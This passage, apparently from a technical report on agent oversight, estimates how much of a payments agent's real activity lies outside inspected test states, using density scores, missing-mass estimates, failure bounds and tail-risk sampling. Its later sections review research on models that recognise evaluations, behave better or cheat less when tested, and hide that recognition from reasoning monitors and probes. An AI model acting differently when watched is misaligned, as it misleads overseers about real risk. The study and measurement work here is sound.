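Luo and colleagues checked the generated states using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets. For the smaller Llama model, the distance from real states was 0.53 for generated states and 1.99 for states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real states. For the larger model, the three distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so its generated states matched the real ones less closely.

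Researchers can steer a language model by adding a direction to its internal states, but strong steering often makes the text incoherent. Adding noise to the altered state and then removing it with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect. The diffusion model's neurons were also good at recognising concepts. Across 113 tasks on the larger Llama model, its best single neuron had an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 82% for the best neuron in Llama.

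None of this gives the company a familiarity score yet. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high prediction error might flag unusual activations, but they leave this to future work. In principle, a diffusion model of this type also defines a likelihood, which someone could compute by adding up how much each step stretches or squeezes the space. However, this score would measure a state's familiarity relative to web pages rather than inspected episodes. The company's 600 inspected states are far too few to train such a model from scratch.

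### How a high density can mislead

A good density model can still rank unfamiliar data as more likely than familiar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number photograph had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model also gave the wrong ranking.

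In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data is simpler than the training data. Similarly, for an accounts agent, a nearly blank invoice might score as more familiar than a real one.

Part of the explanation is spread. For any group of states, the average squared Mahalanobis distance has two parts:

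average d² = (distance from μ to the group's centre)² + (spread of the group)

If ordinary payments are centred on μ with a variance of 9, their average squared distance from μ is 9. A group of fraudulent payments could be centred 2 away from μ with a variance of only 1, which gives an average squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5. The fraudulent payments would then look more familiar than the ordinary ones, even though they are not centred on μ.

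Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised how a small Qwen model's internal states change from layer to layer with nine numbers per text, and measured how far each text's numbers were from those of ordinary texts. On new examples of hate speech, this distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, so it ranked hateful texts as slightly more familiar than harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine numbers, so they contained useful information that the distance used badly. For spam, the distance had an AUROC of 74.2%, ranking spam as less familiar, as intended.

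Differences in text length can make a score look better than it is. Saghir tested another score, which separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the texts were of similar length. If the company's real episodes are longer than its tests, a familiarity score might mostly measure length.

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density may be unlike any real state. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian in d dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away. In 8,000 dimensions that distance is about 89 standard deviations, and almost every sample lies between 87 and 92. A state exactly at the average of all inspected states would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the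 best possible score, even though no inspected state resembles it.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the most fundamental objection, which is that even a density model with no errors can rank the same data differently when the scale changes. Suppose 100 payments are between £100 and £110, and 500 are between £10,000 and £11,000. The small payments have a density of 10 per pound and the large ones 0.5 per pound, so the small ones seem more common. On a logarithmic scale, both ranges have the same width, so the large payments are five times as dense, although the payments and the information about them haven't changed.

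For any invertible change of coordinates g, the new density is

p_new(g(s)) = p(s) / |det J(s)|

where |det J(s)| is the factor by which g stretches volume near s. Rotation and uniform scaling stretch every part of the space equally, so they don't affect the ranking. Other changes can, and Le Lan and Dinh prove that some change of coordinates will produce almost any ranking someone wants. The layers of a language model are themselves changes of coordinates that stretch some parts of the space more than others. Two layers could therefore rank the same payments differently even if neither has lost any information.

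Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates in order to mislead a detector. There is also more reason to measure density in the residual stream than in most other coordinates, since later layers read from it. Le Lan and Dinh's proof doesn't rule out using density there, but the company has to justify its choice of layer with something other than the density itself. Oversight coverage is the share of payments inside a region, so changing coordinates doesn't alter it as long as the region stays the same. However, a density threshold can select a different region in each set of coordinates.

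### Ratios, typical sets and other remedies

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 remedy is to reject states whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. If H is the average of −log p over the reference data, a batch of M states passes when

|(1/M) Σ (−log p(sₘ)) − H| ≤ ε

They set ε by drawing many batches from familiar data held out of training. The test detected the foreign images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed. However, its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model. The test also fails when foreign data has about the same average density as familiar data. Le Lan and Dinh show that the test also depends on the choice of coordinates, because some change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so that every state passes.

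*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) questions whether typical sets explain why models give high likelihoods to images unlike their training data, or whether the models' densities are wrong for such images. Its experiments suggest that even models that give these images a lower likelihood can estimate their density inaccurately. A correct ranking on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a density model is sound.

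*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simple images unlike the training data can lie in a very thin region, where the density is high but the total probability is tiny. It therefore adds a second threshold, accepting an input only if both its likelihood and the estimated number of dimensions around it are high enough. This clearly outperformed likelihood alone on images, although different ways of estimating the number of dimensions gave very different values.

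For the accounts company, a density ratio looks more useful:

ratio(s) = f_inspected(s) / f_background(s)

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the method requires someone to specify a background distribution, which usually means guessing what anomalies look like. The company can use its 5,000 logged payments as the background, so it doesn't have to guess. If 1% of inspected states and 5% of real ones lie in some small neighbourhood, the ratio there is 0.2, so that kind of payment was a fifth as common in the evaluators' inspections as in real use.

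Relative Mahalanobis distance is a simple version of this idea, since subtracting distances amounts to dividing Gaussian densities, up to a constant. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it beat plain Mahalanobis distance by 12 to 14 percentage points in the two cases where the plain version did worst, but it made no difference in the transformer.

The company could also estimate the ratio without fitting either density, by training a classifier to distinguish inspected states from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a state probability c of being inspected, the ratio is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.25. But the classifier would use anything that distinguishes tests from real payments, including details that don't affect the agent's decision.

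A ratio can also look reassuring when there is hardly any evidence. If one of 600 inspected states and 8 of 5,000 real ones lie in a neighbourhood, the ratio is 1.04, but it depends on a single transcript. The company should therefore also require a minimum number of inspected states nearby.

Before using any of these scores to define R, the company can test the ranking on payments it already understands. It could remove every credit note from the inspected set, refit the score, and compare the credit notes with held-out ordinary invoices matched for length. If the credit notes score as more familiar than the invoices, a threshold on that score would count credit notes as covered even when nobody had inspected one. Repeating the test with foreign payments and salaries would show how often the score correctly marks an uninspected kind of payment as unfamiliar.

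## The share of high-stakes actions that fall outside

Once the company has drawn an inspected region, it can measure how much falls outside, either as a share of all the kinds of state the agent can enter or as a share of the actions it actually takes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a test run in which these two shares were very different. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs at random, spent 12 hours on a library that decodes images. Böhme estimated that its 63.6 million inputs had taken 77.6% of the paths it could reach through the library's code. It had missed more than a fifth of the paths, but only about 7 in every million further inputs would take one of them.

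Tests can also cover a larger share of the kinds of action than of the actions themselves. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of payment and the tests include every kind except payroll. If payroll makes up 40% of real payments, the tests cover 99% of the kinds but only 60% of the payments.

The risk depends on the share of actions that are of uninspected kinds, not on the share of kinds that are uninspected. For example, the chance that the next payment is of an uninspected kind is those kinds' combined share of real payments. The share of activation space inspected would be a useless measure, because the space is unbounded and any bounded region takes up 0% of its volume.

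### A separate figure for high-stakes actions

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human oversight could therefore cover 99.2% of such calls without including any irreversible action.

Suppose the accounts agent's 5,000 payments and deletions were among 500,000 tool calls it made in that period, and the rest were file reads and searches. If coverage is 99.5% for the routine calls and 70% for the payments and deletions, overall coverage is still 99.2%. The company therefore has to separate out the high-stakes actions before it measures coverage.

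The simplest way to sort agents' actions is by the type of tool they use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 published agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Stein also rated the tools' stakes by how much decisions matter in the occupations they support. Most of the tools that change things support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions.

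Tool labels can also help identify high-stakes actions. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, describes optional labels for whether a tool only reads data and whether it can destroy data. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive by default, so the list of high-stakes actions will be too long rather than too short. But the labels are only hints and should not be relied on unless they come from a trusted supplier. If a payment tool is mislabelled as read-only, its payments will be left out of the count.

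Sorting actions by tool works well for an agent with a dedicated payment function but badly for general-purpose tools, which Stein found accounted for much of the growth in agents' power to act. A mouse click in a web browser can open a help page or transfer £50,000, so the company would have to look at what each click does.

### Probes for high stakes

A model's internal states offer another way to identify high-stakes actions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise contexts in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about tool use. The probes' average AUROC was above 91%. They performed about as well as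 a medium-sized language model given the same task, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

These results are less impressive when high-stakes cases are rare. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes cases raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Half the cases in the test sets were high-stakes, but only 1% of the accounts agent's calls are payments or deletions. At the same rates, the probe would catch 2,150 of the 5,000 payments and deletions and flag 4,950 routine calls, so 70% of the calls it flagged would be routine. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the tests, but real traffic includes them.

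The cases a probe misses could also distort the coverage figure. Suppose true coverage is 93%, and the probe detects 45% of the covered high-stakes actions but only 20% of the uncovered ones, which look less like its training examples. Coverage among the actions it detects would then be 97%.

Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly, while the better probes combined every token in the conversation. This is a problem for a company that stores only the state just before each tool call.

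Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting improved its accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and having a model that uses more compute check the uncertain cases. For the accounts company, I would count every call to the payment and deletion tools and use a probe only for browser clicks and other general-purpose actions.

### Estimating the unseen share before deployment

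Before release there are no real payments to count, but the test episodes contain a clue about what they missed. Suppose the company sorts the 600 episodes that people read into kinds, and 90 episodes are the only example of their kind. Take one episode out of the pile and ask whether its kind appears among the other 599. The answer is no for exactly those 90 episodes. Repeating this for every episode gives 600 small trials of whether the next episode will be new, and 15% of them come out new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking:

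unseen share ≈ f₁ / n = 90 / 600 = 15%

Here, f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and n is the number of episodes. Statisticians call the unseen share the missing mass.

This works because a rare kind contributes about as much to the estimate, on average, as it does to the true unseen share. A kind with share p appears exactly once in n random draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Its average contribution to the true unseen share is p(1 − p)ⁿ, because all n draws have to miss it. The two differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small.

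Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/n, so the typical error with 600 episodes is at most about 4 percentage points. A guarantee with stated confidence is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound which holds for any distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 600 episodes and 95% confidence, this comes to 21 points, so the unseen share could be anywhere from 0% to 36%.

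Small estimates need particular care. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 0%. But if 0.5% of episodes belonged to a huge number of very rare kinds, a random sample of 600 episodes would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

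The result also depends on how finely the company sorts episodes into kinds. The estimate is 100% if every episode is its own kind and 0% if all payments are one kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 kinds of activity by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 44 and then 78 kinds, and the share of data in kinds with too few examples rose with each split. With still finer kinds, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. These figures are probably too low, because they are raw sample shares, which give no weight to unseen kinds.

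The company can avoid sorting if its region consists of balls around inspected states. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the estimate to points with distances between them, where it becomes the share of points that have no other point within the radius. If 90 of the 600 inspected states have no inspected neighbour that close, about 15% of new test episodes would fall outside the balls. In any number of dimensions, the typical error is at most √(7/n), where n is the number of episodes. That is about 11 percentage points for the 600 read episodes and 2 for the 20,000 graded ones.

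Maurer also gives an example of how much can depend on one episode. Most points are scattered over a sphere in a very high-dimensional space, far from one another, but occasionally a point lies at the centre, within the radius of them all. A sample covers almost nothing unless it includes the central point, in which case it covers everything. The estimate is still valid for the company's current sample, but it can't be used to predict what a new set of 600 episodes would cover after the next release.

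### When the future differs from the sample

Böhme uses Good–Turing to put a limit on the risk that remains after a fuzzer has found no errors. An input that triggers an error for the first time is by definition a new kind of input, so the chance that the next input reveals an error can't exceed the chance that it is of a new kind. For the image library, 447 paths had come up exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, which puts the limit at 7 in a million. After 24 hours the limit was below 1 in a million. The time it took to find the last new path, which testers might use instead, swung by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

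The argument requires a test that recognises errors when they happen. It also assumes that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same. Many fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by concentrating on inputs similar to those that recently uncovered something new. The estimates were still reasonably accurate in experiments on six programs, and they improved as the runs went on.

An agent's deployment breaks the assumption more seriously. People wrote or selected the test episodes, so the 15% applies only to further episodes from the same source. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of real payments are of kinds missing from the tests and the rest have the same mix as the tests. The unseen share in real use is then 20% + 0.8 × 15% = 32%, and counting singletons in the tests cannot detect the extra 17 points. Drawing test episodes from past traffic, as deployment simulation does,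 would reduce this error.

Real use also changes after release, so an estimate made before release could be badly out of date by the time anyone relies on it. Stein found that tools that change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% of tool use, measured by downloads, in the 16 months to February 2026. Anthropic reports that its coding agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

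### Counting after deployment

After release the company no longer needs Good–Turing, because it can check each logged action against the region. If 4,650 of the 5,000 high-stakes actions fall inside, coverage is 93%. This is an exact count for the logged period. As an estimate for the same deployment over a longer period, it has a 95% interval of

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 5,000) = 0.7 percentage points either way

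provided the actions are independent. They usually aren't. Suppose the actions come from 100 customers, with 50 actions each, and a customer who pays suppliers in an unusual way does so every time. If ρ is the correlation between two actions by the same customer in whether they are covered, and m is the number of actions per customer, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 5,000 actions carry as much information as 318 independent ones, and the interval widens to 2.8 points either way. If each customer's actions are either all covered or all uncovered, the company effectively has a sample of 100, and the interval is about 5 points either way. More payments from the same customers would barely narrow the interval.

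Large customers can also dominate the figure. Suppose one customer made 4,000 of the 5,000 payments and deletions, and all 4,000 were covered. Only 650 of the other customers' 1,000 would then be covered, so coverage would be 93% overall but 65% for everyone else. The company should report coverage for each customer as well as the total. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its own data, where deployments that make many tool calls count for more than those that need only a few.

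Pal and colleagues propose weighting each uncovered kind by the consequences of getting it wrong. Suppose all 5,000 actions were payments, and the 4,650 covered ones averaged £1,000 while the 350 uncovered ones averaged £20,000. The uncovered payments would be 7% of the count but 60% of the money.

### From coverage to a limit on failures

Coverage becomes a statement about risk when the company combines it with a failure rate. Let C be coverage, r the failure rate among real actions inside the region, and q the failure rate among those outside. The overall failure rate is

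C × r + (1 − C) × q

This is the same form as Pal and colleagues' division of a model's accuracy into a part with enough data behind it and a part without. The company has no evidence about q, but q can't exceed 1, so

failure rate ≤ C × r + (1 − C)

If people found no failures in the 600 episodes they read, r is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. With C = 93%, the limit is

0.93 × 0.5% + 7% ≈ 7.5%

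Almost all of this limit comes from the uncovered part. Reading another 600 episodes of the familiar kinds without finding a failure would lower it by only 0.2 points, while raising coverage to 96.5% would lower it to 4.0%. With the wider interval for clustered customers, coverage (C) could be as low as 90.2%, which would raise the limit to 10.3%.

The limit is a worst case because it assumes that every uncovered action fails. The company can replace that assumption with evidence by reading a random sample of the uncovered actions. If it reads 60 of the 350 and finds no failures, q is below about 5%, and the limit drops from 7.5% to 0.8%. The payments have already gone out by then, so the sample can help the company decide whether to keep running the agent, but it can't prevent any failures already in the log.

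Even a low failure rate can produce many failures over enough actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when to let an agent act without approval, calculates that a failure rate of 0.5% means five expected failures in 1,000 actions and a 99.3% chance of at least one. It also notes that ten approvals in a row without a problem are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 25.9%.

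### Whether the test rate carries over

The calculation assumes that the failure rate in the tests also holds for real actions inside the region. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a similar condition the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. They study dangerous multi-step tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, where evaluators test each step separately.

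A change in the mix of actions can break the assumption, even if each kind of action stays as reliable as it was in testing. Suppose 60 of the 600 episodes involved foreign currency. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate for foreign-currency actions could be about 5%. If half of the covered actions in real use involve foreign currency, r could be 2.5% instead of 0.5%, and the limit on all failures rises from 7.5% to 9.3%. The company could correct for this by calculating a failure rate for each kind of action and weighting it by its share of real use, but the rates for rare kinds would be based on very few episodes.

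Human involvement can also change the failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that the operator needs to know how often an agent fails without review, which trials under review don't measure.

Averages can also hide failures that happen together. Suppose 1% of customers have a faulty set-up in which the agent gets both the payee check and the amount check wrong. Each check then fails 1% of the time on average. Someone who treated these failures as independent would expect both checks to fail in 0.01% of payments, but the true figure is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that a limit on success rates has to hold after every possible history, not just on average.

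For tasks with several steps, how much a clean test record shows about risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps and ten failed test attempts at each. They ask how many attempts an agent could make in real use with the evidence still supporting a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent could make at least 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A per-action limit therefore does not limit what a persistent agent, or a persistent attacker using one, could eventually achieve.

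### Rare failures from a familiar state

An inspected episode usually shows only one thing the agent did from a given state. Because software normally samples each token from the model's probabilities, the same state could lead to a correct payment 9,999 times and a wrong one once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers per request, an automatic judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of those could be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe.

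Sampling 10,000 answers for each state would be expensive, so the researchers use importance sampling, in which they sample from a model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. They make the less safe model by steering the original, then blend the two to keep the answers realistic. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, u(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k answers is

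risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ)

Suppose the accounts agent sends a wrong payment from some state once in 10,000 runs, and the unsafe version does so once in 10 runs. In 500 runs, the original would probably make no mistakes. The unsafe version would make about 50, with an average weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

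Tail-risk estimation measures how often the model would fail in one situation, so it can't replace coverage. But the company could use it to get a better value for r by estimating the risk from each inspected state instead of recording a single pass. The 7% of actions outside the region would still add 7 percentage points to the limit on failures.

The results also raise doubts about whether evidence from one inspected state applies to nearby states. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. Two wordings of the same request could easily produce internal states that are close together, although the study didn't measure this. If they do, anyone who groups those states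 into one region would be applying evidence about a safe wording to a dangerous one.

To forecast the worst case in future use, Angell and colleagues estimate the share of requests whose risk is below some level τ. If that share is F, the chance that at least one of n future requests exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

With F = 99.99% and 5,000 requests, the chance is 39%. The forecasts were accurate when tested, but the test was easy. It split 7,725 reworded requests at random into a known set and an unseen set, so nearly every unseen request had close variants in the known set. Like Good–Turing, the forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as past ones.

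The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and so far the researchers have applied it only to single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first. For an agent, the company would again have to simulate the tools. The correction p(x)/u(x) would also become a product over dozens of steps, so a few runs with very large corrections could determine the estimate.

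## Models that can tell tests from real use

The company's 7.5% limit on failures holds only if payments that look alike fail equally often in testing and in real use. A model that recognises tests can break this assumption for every kind of payment. Even if the company matched its tests to real traffic by payee, amount and currency, the agent might still take more care in the tests.

Suppose the agent recognises a share e of its tests and never misbehaves in those. In the rest, it misbehaves at the same rate m as in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − e)m, so n episodes without a failure give a 95% limit of about

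m ≤ 3 / (n(1 − e))

With a clean record over 600 episodes, the limit on m is 0.5% if the agent recognises none of them as tests, 5% if it recognises 90% and 50% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, a clean record puts no limit on m. Reducing recognition from 99% to 90% tightens the limit as much as reading ten times as many episodes, which is one reason to replay real traffic instead of writing tests by hand.

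### Probes for "this is a test"

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used six sets of contrasting examples. In one pair, a user asks the model whether it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe is the difference between two averages:

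v = (average activation in "test" examples) − (average activation in "deployment" examples)

A text's score is the average of h · v over its tokens, where h is the activation at a token. The researchers built a probe for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. For each dataset, they kept the layer that worked best on a benchmark of questions labelled as testing or deployment. The six chosen probes had AUROCs between 64.2% and 82.9% on that benchmark. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the layers and to train the top probe.

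The next best probe, trained on other data, scored 81.6%. A random direction scored 51.7%, prompt length 58.4% and a count of special characters 59.8%, so the probe detected more than length or punctuation. It also classified most prompts from three of four safety evaluations as tests, including every prompt in an insider-trading scenario.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used only 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's internal state space that distinguishes tests from real use. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the direction separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 70% at the best layer. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the distinction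 was already present before any training as an assistant.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of 71.4%, and 13 did no better than chance. In nearly every model, a probe on its activations separated tests from real use better than its answers did, though the two measures used different prompts.

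### Recognition that the model doesn't write down

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a judge model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Models can make fewer of these remarks while recognising more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But a question about testing is itself a hint, so the answers don't establish what the models had recognised while they were working.

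Researchers therefore build models that visibly change their behavior when they recognize a test. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes one that Hua and colleagues made from Llama Nemotron 49B. They trained it first on synthetic documents and then on examples, until it wrote Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in code that show what kind of data a variable holds. The model also learned to treat any contact with "Wood Labs", a fictional evaluation company, as a test.

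In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models with the type-hint habit, a Nemotron model and a smaller Qwen3.5 model. They regenerated parts of the models' written reasoning until their monitor found no remarks about evaluation. Type hints were still more common in evaluation-like tasks, by 7.0 percentage points in the Nemotron model and 65.3 points in the Qwen model. Probes trained only on non-coding examples still distinguished the two settings, with AUROCs of 81% and 71%.

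Those scores show that the setting affects the activations even when the text doesn't mention it, but not that a probe can tell whether a model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to measure that with a version of Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited transcripts removed most of the reasoning about tests but kept the sign. The model then produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge benchmark and in 14.8% of real chats. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset where they tried it.

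They then tried to use activations to predict the sign before it appeared. The table gives the median AUROC over four datasets for the best version of each tool, with activations read just before the model began reasoning.

| Tool | Versions tried | Best median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 10 | 66.1% |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 71.7% |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 63.2% |

Even these scores are optimistic, because they come from picking the best of many versions. A probe built from contrasting prompts like those Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 48.5%, slightly worse than chance.

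But the sign is an imperfect record of whether the model recognised a test. On two sets of agent tasks, the model produced it in only 6.3% and 0.4% of cases, even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The sign also tracked the cues that had led the original model to remark on test questions, but not those that had led it to remark on the intent behind a request. Some of the tools' apparent mistakes could therefore be cases where the model recognised a test but left out the sign. Even so, the company shouldn't rely on any of these tools to identify which of its 600 episodes the agent recognised as tests.

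### Frontier models in late 2026

Anthropic already checks whether its own models recognize tests without saying so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

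The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. A score of 6 could describe an agent that double-checks an invoice because it suspects a test, or a more worrying one that would have paid the wrong person if it had not suspected a test. The 43% also depends on interpretability tools, whose readings of single episodes may be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

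Written reasoning may become a poorer check on these readings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of their reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

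One small experiment measured an effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than most tests contain. But if a similar gap exists for payments, a company whose tests are recognisable as tests could measure about a fifth of the real failure rate.

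### Why distance can miss the mark

Suppose an internal state consists of 8,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that, along one direction, states average 5 in tests and 0 in real use. A threshold of 2.5 along that direction would sort more than 99% of states correctly.

By ordinary distance, a test state is barely farther from a real state than from another test state. Two test states are typically √16,000 = 126.5 apart, while a test state and a real one are √(16,000 + 25) = 126.6 apart. If the company chose a radius that covered 95% of held-back test states, the same radius would cover about 93% of real payments. The company would report high coverage even though the agent's states marked nearly every inspected episode as a test and nearly every payment as real. Inspecting more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all be marked as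 tests.

Counting features can also miss the difference between tests and real payments. Suppose the rule is that a payment is covered when all its active features occur in inspected states. A feature for "this is a test" is active in the tests but not in real payments, so the rule doesn't check it when assessing a real payment. To catch the difference, the company would have to count a missing feature as a difference too.

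### A classifier for the gap

The classifier used to estimate a density ratio is better than distance at finding what distinguishes inspected states from real ones. It learns to separate the two sets and can put nearly all its weight on the one direction that differs, whereas distance weights every direction equally. If the classifier does no better than chance on new states, the company has some evidence that the two sets are alike at that layer and token, at least in ways that kind of classifier can detect.

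The classifier's score has to come from states held back from training. With 600 inspected states, 600 real ones and 8,000 numbers per state, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training states perfectly, even if the labels are random. On 200 held-back states of each kind, a useless classifier would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of trials. Each customer's payments should also all go in either the training set or the held-back set. Otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising customers.

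Most companies will probably get a high score, but the reason may be unrelated to evaluation awareness. For example, test invoices might be shorter, carry placeholder names or all have the same date. Donnelly and colleagues found an extreme case in one benchmark, where every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". The opening word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 97.3%.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this objection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained an ordinary probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests of similar length, then had another model rewrite the users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A second probe was trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, so format no longer indicated a prompt's purpose. The table shows how often each probe classified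 a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

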